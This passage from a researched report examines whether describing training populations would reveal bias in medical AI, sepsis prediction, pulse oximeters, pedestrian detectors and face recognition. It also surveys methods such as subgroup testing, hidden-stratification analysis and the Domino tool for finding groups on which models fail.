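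This is strong evidence that the original training data lacked something important, but the new images supplied uncommon diseases and more reliable diagnoses as well as dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatologists, who often label training images, were less accurate on dark skin and uncommon diseases. The older training sets may therefore have contained more wrong labels for those patients, and fine-tuning would have helped correct for those errors too.

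Later work attributes more of the fall to disease than to skin tone. One of the three programs in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* showed no drop on dark skin when the researchers considered only common diseases. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) confirms a small skin-tone effect on the same images. It also cites earlier evidence from a commercial teledermatology system that the mix of conditions mattered more than demographics. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools results from many studies, reports an average AUC 0.07 lower for darker skin. A 29% fall from an AUC of 0.90 would be a loss of at least 0.26, so skin tone probably explains only part of it.

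A gap of 0.07 is still big enough to delay the diagnosis of some cancers. A developer who adds photographs of dark skin but includes only common diseases may leave much of the problem unsolved. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* similarly concludes that demographic balance alone does not resolve bias.

It is unclear how reliable the improvement from fine-tuning is. The researchers used some of the 207 images of dark skin for fine-tuning, which left even fewer for the final comparison. The fine-tuning and test images also came from the same collection, so the benefit might be smaller at a clinic with different cameras or patients.

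### When another hospital's data makes results worse

Developers often respond to a narrow training population by adding records from another hospital. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays. They trained one model on one hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital, then tested both models on patients from the two hospitals. They compared accuracy in the worst of four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

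Adding data from the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the extra images came from one of the hospitals used for testing and so should have been the most helpful. When the researchers kept the total number of training images constant, this share rose to 51%.

They attribute most of the harm to a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in a collection from Boston but in only 1.3% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scanners and procedures leave traces in an image that a model can use to work out where the image came from. A model trained on both collections can then reduce its average error during training by leaning toward pneumonia for Boston patients and against it for NIH patients. This makes it more likely to miss pneumonia in NIH patients and to raise false alarms for healthy Boston patients.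 In 37 of the 47 cases where results got worse, accuracy changed in the way one would expect if the model were using this shortcut.

Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, which is easier to see on an X-ray, but rarely with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues also tried discarding images until the disease was equally common in both hospitals' data. This often helped, but sometimes the balanced set gave worse results than one hospital's data alone or all the data from both.

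Some of the loss may come from the choice of threshold, since a model trained on more healthy patients may need a lower threshold to flag disease. Typical accuracy in the worst group was only 16% for pneumonia, and harm was more common when the added collection had a lower rate of disease. The four groups were defined by hospital and diagnosis, not by age, sex or ethnicity. But if the second hospital served most of the Black patients in the combined data, the same shortcut would concentrate missed cases among them, even though adding that hospital had made the training population more diverse.

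### Fairness that does not carry over

Developers can also keep the same training population and change how the model learns from it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used six training methods to train 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. One method showed the model images from underrepresented groups more often. Others tried to remove information about age, sex or race from the model's internal representation of each image.

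With ordinary training, the model's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Several of the special training methods closed this gap with little loss of overall AUC. However, for models that identify normal X-rays, smaller gaps in error rates tended to come with larger gaps in how well the estimated risks matched the true ones.

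Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of a finding and a patient trait that they examined, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the link was positive but weak. In the remaining eight, fairness in Boston predicted fairness at other hospitals reasonably well.

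A model that is fair at one hospital can be unfair at another because the move harms one group more. Yang and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Stanford to identify patients with no disease. At Stanford, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at nearly the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A model card with subgroup results from Stanford would have been accurate but misleading for a buyer in Boston.

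The models that remained fairest at new hospitals tended to be those whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race. This predicted fairness at new hospitals better than the size of the fairness gap at the original hospital did. Removing such information may not always be appropriate, since sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer. Because the experiment added no new patients to the training data, it shows the limits of correcting a model using one hospital's records but doesn't test whether collecting better records would help.

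### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large model already trained on a huge dataset, and fine-tune it for a particular diagnosis. The earlier experiments might not apply to such models, because pretraining could supply what the fine-tuning data lack. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the mix of patients can still matter, but its effects are less predictable than Larrazabal and colleagues' results suggested.

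Alloula and colleagues varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, keeping the total number of examples the same. They tested the two large radiology models, for which balancing by sex or race did little, and smaller networks on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Neither scarcity in pretraining nor poor initial results reliably predicted which groups gained most from extra data. For example, patients with support devices visible on their X-rays supplied less than 20% of one model's pretraining data, yet adding more of their images in fine-tuning did not reduce the model's error on them.

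The effect of the patient mix on error depends heavily on how much of the model the developers retrain. Alloula and colleagues adjusted only a network's last layer in most of their tests. When they retrained whole networks, some effects of the patient mix were up to ten times as strong. Larrazabal and colleagues had retrained the whole network, which may be one reason they found a clear effect of sex. A buyer who knows only the composition of the fine-tuning data cannot tell how much it affected the model.

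Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, retrained whole foundation models on images from patients under 60, patients aged 60 and over, or a mixture. The two tasks were detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. For each task, they compared a model pretrained on that kind of medical image with a general-purpose image model. They kept the number of healthy examples fixed and increased the number of diseased ones from 100 to 500 for X-rays and from 100 to 400 for eye photographs.

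No mix of ages was best throughout. The models were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when most of the patients a model rates likeliest to have the disease do have it. With 100 X-rays showing disease, the specialist model scored 0.54 after training on mixed ages, 0.60 on younger patients alone and about 0.64 on older patients alone. With 300, the mixture beat younger patients alone, and with 500, neither age group alone was significantly better than the mixture. As the number of X-rays showing disease increased, younger patients' data became relatively more useful for the specialist model, and older patients' data for the general one. For the eye photographs, older patients' data became relatively more useful for both models.

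Strangely, a mixture of ages did worse than either age group alone. This could be due to chance, because the study's intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of test patients but not for variation between training runs. Only four of the twelve comparisons between a single-age set and a mixture remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The main scores also combine test patients of all ages, and the separate results by age were exploratory. The study is therefore better evidence against a fixed rule for mixing ages than for any particular mix.

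Neither study changed the population used to pretrain the large models. Alloula and colleagues' two radiology models were each pretrained on more than a million images, and repeating that training with different patients would be expensive. Researchers have therefore largely not tested whether a more diverse pretraining population would shrink the gaps, although the gaps persist. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that evaluations of foundation models for chest X-rays found larger disparities in groups defined by more than one trait, including Black women.

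### From experiments to products in use

An experiment can prove that the training population causes a gap only if nothing else changes with it. Larrazabal and colleagues came closest to this by holding the number of images and the number of cases of each disease constant. The kidney and skin studies show that new data can narrow a gap, but not which feature of the data narrowed it. This seriously limits their use to a developer deciding what data to collect next.

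Experiments like these cannot show how common such gaps are in the products hospitals buy. The researchers mostly used public collections and models they had trained themselves. The 43% figure from Compton and colleagues is a share of the combinations they could make from four collections and nine diagnostic labels, not of hospitals that share data. Cao notes that the veterans' health system never put DeepMind's kidney model into use, so the model's poorer performance for women did not affect their care there. Companies may train on larger private datasets, adjust their thresholds for each hospital, or do neither. Measuring how often their products fail particular groups requires testing those products on the patients they are used on.

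## Independent tests of systems in hospitals, on roads and in policing

Outside researchers have tested some of the products that hospitals, drivers and police forces use, and have found serious faults in several of them. Often an accurate statement of the training population would not have revealed the fault beforehand, because the fault had little to do with who was in the data.

### Epic's sepsis model

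Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplied health-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

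*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alarm threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already noticed many of the cases it caught. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly.

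Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had chosen a low alarm threshold, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would have made the model miss even more cases, and the choice of threshold does not affect the AUC.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, offers a better explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians recognized and when. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's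 definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

In a later test on 77,000 patients at Michigan, much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data that showed what doctors already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture.

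Accuracy also varied by hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found an average AUC of 0.65 across 11 sets of results. Nine of the sets came from a study of different hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common.

A buyer who knew that Epic's figures came from only three sites would have had good reason to run a local test. But to find the main fault, the buyer needed to know how Epic defined sepsis and which scores it had counted. Even a complete account of the patients' ages, sexes and ethnicities would not have revealed it.

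Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the first version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUC fell very little when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so Epic seems to have largely corrected the timing problem. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences in accuracy beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

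The new version still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold score needed to catch 60% was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold.

The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers followed Epic's advice to leave those scores out. At Michigan this excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis. Counting them as missed cases would have lowered sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. This known limitation affects some hospitals far more than others, depending on how quickly they run blood tests.

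The results still depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.85 under one standard definition and 0.94 under another. The AUC also depended on which patients were included. Under the definition used to train the model, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home. Few of them had sepsis, and including them made the model's task easier.

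Hospitals train the second version on their own records, so Epic cannot describe the model's training population without an account from each hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that 95 healthcare organizations used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems use commercial programs to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used programs in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and costs.

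Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The program did not use race as an input. Its developers trained it to predict next year's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons for the spending gap, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

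This is an example of label bias. A model card with the usual subgroup results would have concealed it, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with a middling score, for example, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the prediction target caused the problem by training three new models on the same patients with the same inputs and changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. All three models had the same training population, so a fuller description of it could not have revealed the problem.

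The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a retrained model could achieve.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%. Doctors, who made the final decision about many patients, had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

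Stating plainly that the program predicted health care spending would have been enough to alert an informed buyer, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health care system spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. It is not an AI system, but hospital models often use its readings as inputs, so errors in the readings can cause errors in the models' outputs.

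Some pulse oximeters are less accurate on dark skin, especially when oxygen is low. Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). When the oximeter gave a reassuring reading of 92% to 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. An advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded in 2022 that the difference puts patients with dark skin at greater risk, although other factors, such as poor circulation, explain part of it.

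Researchers first reported this problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Yet the FDA's 2013 guidance accepted tests on as few as ten healthy volunteers, of whom only two needed to have dark skin.

The measure of accuracy made the problem worse because it combined everyone's errors into one figure. This figure was the square root of the average squared error, and the usual limit for a finger clip was three percentage points. If a device is typically off by two points for eight light-skinned volunteers and by four points for two dark-skinned ones, the combined figure is about 2.5, so the device passes. The figure also does not show whether readings are too high or too low. A reading that is too high is more dangerous because it can delay treatment.

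In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter tests in draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. The draft recommends testing each device on at least 150 volunteers, at least a quarter of them with dark skin. Testers would assess skin tone both by matching it to a color chart and by measuring it with an instrument. A device that performed comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent statement on its label. Manufacturers could also submit data on oximeters already on sale. Undark (2025) reports that the agency intended to review such data within 30 days and publish a list of the reviewed devices.

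These recommendations would not be binding even in a final version, and in April 2026 the FDA's website still marked the document as a draft that was not for implementation. Manufacturers had been slow to follow the earlier advice. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin color.

Buyers could have learned from an accurate description of the volunteers that the manufacturer had barely tested the pulse oximeter on dark skin, but not how large the error was. A description of the training population would be even less help for a model that uses the oximeter's readings, because the model could be trained on thousands of Black patients whose recorded oxygen levels were too high.

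The error can spread to the diagnosis of sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Clinics often judge its severity partly by how far the patient's oxygen falls. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research at Mass General Brigham that compared oxygen-based severity scores with direct measurements of airflow. The oxygen-based method counted roughly 20% fewer of the airflow events in Black participants than in white ones. A model trained to predict these scores would repeat the error.

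### Pedestrian detection

Self-driving cars and automatic brakes need software that recognizes people in the road. Outside researchers can rarely examine a car maker's own software, so most tests that compare results by age or skin tone use detectors that other researchers have published.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), using street photographs in which they had labeled pedestrians by age, sex and skin tone. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and at night they missed women more often than men. An earlier version of the study, from 2023, reported that accuracy was about 7.5 points lower for people with dark skin than for people with light skin, and that the gap widened in dim or low-contrast scenes.

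Poor lighting doesn't seem to explain the whole difference in detection by skin tone. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found a gap of about five points that remained after they accounted for the time of day and for people who were partly hidden. Their training images showed far more people with light skin than with dark skin. The gap narrowed when they gave more weight during training to errors on people with dark skin, which suggests that the mix of people in the images was part of the cause.

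A shortage of children in the training data could likewise explain some of the errors on children, but children are also harder to detect at the same distance because they take up less of the picture. A statement that few of the training images showed children would have been a useful warning, but developers often could not have written one. Public driving datasets typically mark each person as a pedestrian without recording age or skin tone, so Li and colleagues had to add those labels themselves.

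These results do not show how often a car on sale would hit a child. Carmakers train their systems on private data and may combine several cameras with radar. A car also has many chances to detect someone as it approaches, while these tests measured detection in single photographs.

Track tests of real cars avoid this problem, but they have rarely compared groups of people. The American Automobile Association tested automatic brakes on four models in 2019. At 20 miles per hour, the cars hit a child-sized dummy in 89% of runs and an adult-sized one in 60%. But the child dummy darted out from between two parked cars while the adult dummy crossed in the open, so the results are not a fair comparison by age. The systems were ineffective at night.

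In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reported night tests of three cars using an adult-sized dummy in different clothes. Two of the cars hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, and reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing made them less likely to slow down. The third car avoided the dummy in all but one run. The institute did not establish whether training data, sensors or software caused the failures. A description of pedestrians by age, sex and skin tone would not have predicted them, because the risk rose when the same dummy wore reflective strips. To anticipate the failures, a buyer would have needed test results broken down by lighting and clothing.

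### Face recognition

The best-known audit of commercial face software is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

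The companies had not described their training populations in enough detail for a buyer to foresee this. In two public collections of faces that researchers commonly used for testing, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well on them while failing many people with dark skin. An accurate description of the data would probably have raised suspicion, but only separate results by skin tone and sex could show the size of the problem.

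All three companies soon released better versions. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17% for IBM, 4% for Face++ and under 2% for Microsoft. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, but it had also improved the program in other ways, so the lower error rate does not prove that the data caused the original errors. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

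Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests identification programs that developers submit. In 2019 its researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published results by demographic group for 189 programs, using more than 18 million photographs of about 8 million people. When the programs judged whether two photographs showed the same person, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In searches of US police photographs, false matches were most common for Black women, although some of the most accurate programs showed little or no difference between groups.

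NIST did not have the developers' training data and did not investigate the cause. However, several programs from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of people in the training data affects these rates. A buyer who knew that a program was trained mainly on white faces would therefore have had some reason to expect more false matches for other faces, but could not have predicted whether the rate would be twice as high or a hundred times as high.

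NIST continues to test new programs as developers submit them. In its later results, false match rates still vary far more between groups than the rates at which programs fail to match two images of the same person. False match rates are often highest for older women born in West Africa and lowest for men born in Eastern Europe.

In December 2025 the UK government published the National Physical Laboratory's test results for a program that British police were using to search the national police database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the test database wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. These rates depend on the match threshold, which the police choose and which nobody could have learned from a description of the training population. *The Guardian*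 reported that police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

### Wrongful arrests

A false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry security camera image to his old driver's license photo. Police then showed his picture, among others, to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft but had watched the video. The contractor picked out Williams, and police treated this as confirmation.

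Three years later the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. A face recognition search had returned her as a possible match, and the victim then chose her old police photograph from a lineup.

*The Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after false facial recognition matches by January 2025. It found that police had often skipped basic checks, such as whether the suspect had an alibi. Most of the people arrested were Black, which fits the higher false match rates that NIST measured for Black people. But eight cases are too few to establish a rate, and police may also search for Black suspects more often. Nobody has shown that gaps in training data caused any of these arrests.

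Even a program with equal error rates for every group would sometimes suggest the wrong person. A larger database is more likely to contain someone else who closely resembles the culprit. A photograph lineup provides little protection, because the software has selected a person who looks like the culprit and a witness may make the same mistake. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result or a lineup that directly follows one. A clear warning about using results this way would have been more relevant to these arrests than a description of the training population.

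### Answers for each case

| Case | Would an accurate statement of the training population have revealed the fault? | More useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | No, though the small number of sites was a reason to test locally | How Epic defined sepsis, and which scores it counted |
| Health-needs algorithm | No | That it predicted cost, and how sick patients with the same score were |
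| Pulse oximeters | Partly: an account of the test volunteers would have shown how few had dark skin | Size and direction of the error by skin tone |
| Models that use oximeter readings | No | Accuracy of the oximeters on dark skin |
| Published pedestrian detectors | Partly, if developers had recorded age and skin tone | Miss rates by age, skin tone and lighting |
| Automatic brakes | Probably not | Track results by lighting and clothing |
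| Programs in *Gender Shades* | Probably in part | Error rates by skin tone and sex together |
| Face identification programs | Partly | False match rates by group at the threshold in use |
| Wrongful arrests | Not shown in any case | Rules against treating a match as sufficient evidence |

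## How developers search for groups on which a model fails

Before releasing a model, developers need to search for groups on which it fails, because a model card cannot list a failure that nobody has looked for. The simplest search starts with groups the developer can name.

### Testing groups named in advance

The developer picks traits that might matter, divides the test patients by each trait and calculates the model's error for each group. Combining traits gives narrower groups, such as Black women or women under 20. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, with three public collections of chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and the NIH. They trained neural networks on each collection and on all three together, 707,626 images in total. They compared patients by sex and age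 and, in Boston, also by race and type of health insurance, a rough proxy for income.

They chose to measure underdiagnosis, the share of X-rays with a recorded disease that the network labeled "no finding". If a hospital used such a network to decide whom doctors should see first, the patients in these X-rays would go to the back of the queue.

In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Combining traits revealed differences within these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. But only about 1% of the NIH images, or roughly 64 of the 6,373 in the test set, came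 from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a foundation model on the Boston X-rays and found that underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

Counting a different error can reverse the ranking of groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated what share of the patients the network cleared were ill. That share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. Few of the younger patients were ill overall, so few of those the network cleared could be ill.

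### Criticism of the underdiagnosis study

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, accept that the error rates differed but argue that the study could not show why. The rates may have differed because the study used the same threshold for every group, although the share of healthy patients varied. At Stanford, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of women under 40. In Boston, according to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), it applied to 31% of white patients and 38% of Black patients.

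Such differences weaken one of the study's main arguments. The groups with the most underdiagnosis also had the fewest healthy patients wrongly flagged as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as proof that the networks were biased toward calling these patients healthy, not just less accurate for them. But applying a single threshold to groups with different disease rates can produce the same pattern.

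The labels may also be unreliable because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* warns that such software can misread negative or uncertain statements. The software's "no finding" label scored as low as 0.76 out of a perfect 1 when compared with radiologists' own readings.

The radiologists may also have biased the labels by overlooking disease more often in some groups. A network that copied their mistakes would then appear accurate, while one that detected the disease they missed would appear to raise false alarms.

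Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' biases. They also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal across groups even where disease rates differ, because a sick patient whom the network labels healthy is harmed either way. That is a good reason to report the gap, but a developer who wants to close it still needs to know its cause, because new thresholds would not correct wrong labels.

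### False alarms when testing hundreds of groups

Combining traits quickly produces many groups. The Boston data had two sexes, five age bands, six racial or ethnic categories and three types of insurance. That makes 16 groups defined by one trait, 91 defined by two, and 503 in total when groups can be defined by one to four traits.

Suppose a developer tests all 503 groups with a statistical test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, about 25 groups would appear to have a problem (503 × 0.05 ≈ 25). Testing only the 16 single-trait groups would still give a 56% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^16), if the tests were independent.

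The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each test then uses a threshold of about 0.01%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But the stricter threshold misses more real problems. If a model's sensitivity is 90% in general and 80% in a group with 100 cases of the disease, an uncorrected test would detect the difference about 81% of the time, and a corrected test about 19% of the time.

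A developer with access to more patients can instead use the ordinary test to pick out suspicious groups, then test only those on new patients. The second test would probably flag only one or two of the 25 false alarms again. Both tests would flag the group with 100 cases about 65% of the time, provided the second sample also had 100 cases. The new data would also give a fairer estimate of the gap, because the groups that look worst in a large search usually do so partly by chance.

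New patients are hardest to find for the narrowest groups. If the traits in the Boston data were independent, a test set of 36,421 X-rays would contain about one from a Native American woman aged 20 to 40 on Medicaid. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues gave no results for groups of 15 or fewer, whose confidence intervals would have been too wide to be useful.

### Hidden subtypes within a diagnosis

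Developers cannot divide patients by a trait that nobody recorded. A label such as "hip fracture" covers breaks of different types and severity, and a model may detect some of them much less reliably than others. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) looked for such subtypes in several collections of X-rays.

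Developers can have a specialist label the subtypes in the test data. A hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of those a radiologist labeled as cervical and 90.0% of those labeled as subtle. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so they hardly affected the overall figure. This method takes a lot of specialist time and finds only the subtypes that the specialist thinks to list.

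A specialist can instead review the model's mistakes and look for a pattern. A radiologist who did this for a model that detects collapsed lungs found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so it did worse on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data had drains.

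Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the subtypes automatically. They grouped images with similar features, as computed by the network, and compared the groups' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same method largely failed to separate the subtypes that the radiologist had identified.

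### Automatic searches for error groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate version of this search. Their program, also called Domino, works in three steps.

1. It uses a separate model, trained on pairs of images and captions, to turn each test image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists.
2. It sorts the images into groups that have similar content and similar errors.
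3. It compares each group with a large collection of phrases and picks the phrase that best describes what sets the group apart.

In the second step, Domino looks for the groups that best explain the data as a whole. It scores each image by

sum over groups j of P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ,

where z is the list of numbers, y the correct label and ŷ the prediction of the model under test. Raising γ gives more weight to shared errors and less to similar content.

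Domino's developers tested it on 1,235 cases, each with a known weak group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created each weak group by making it rare in the training data, linking it misleadingly to the diagnosis, or giving it wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the weak groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the group correctly a little over a third of the time.

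Domino missed nearly two-thirds of these groups, so when it finds none, that is weak evidence that a model has no failure groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, and recommend that developers keep running ordinary tests on representative, accurately labeled data.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, extended Domino to use radiologists' reports and technical records about each scan as well as the images. They trained chest X-ray models with one of three deliberate weaknesses:

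- a misleading link between medical devices, such as tubes, and the absence of a collapsed lung;
- a shortage of side-view images showing an enlarged heart;
- wrong labels on 30% of the abnormal frontal images.

The scores below show what share of the ten most typical images in the best group had the planted trait, on average. The last row shows what share of all misclassified images had it.

| Information used | Misleading link | Rare view | Wrong labels |
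|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and scan records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Scan records only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Scan records were most useful for the rare view because they state the view. Grouping the images barely helped with wrong labels, but the word "portable" kept appearing in the descriptions of the error groups. This was a useful clue for anyone who knew that portable machines take frontal images.

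*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first identifies features a person would recognize, such as a bird's size, and bases its answer on them. The method finds the features most responsible for the model's mistakes, groups mistakes that involve the same features, and lists those features as an explanation. On four collections of non-medical images, it scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on the same ten-image measure, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. But the method needs training images with complete and accurate feature labels, which few hospitals have.

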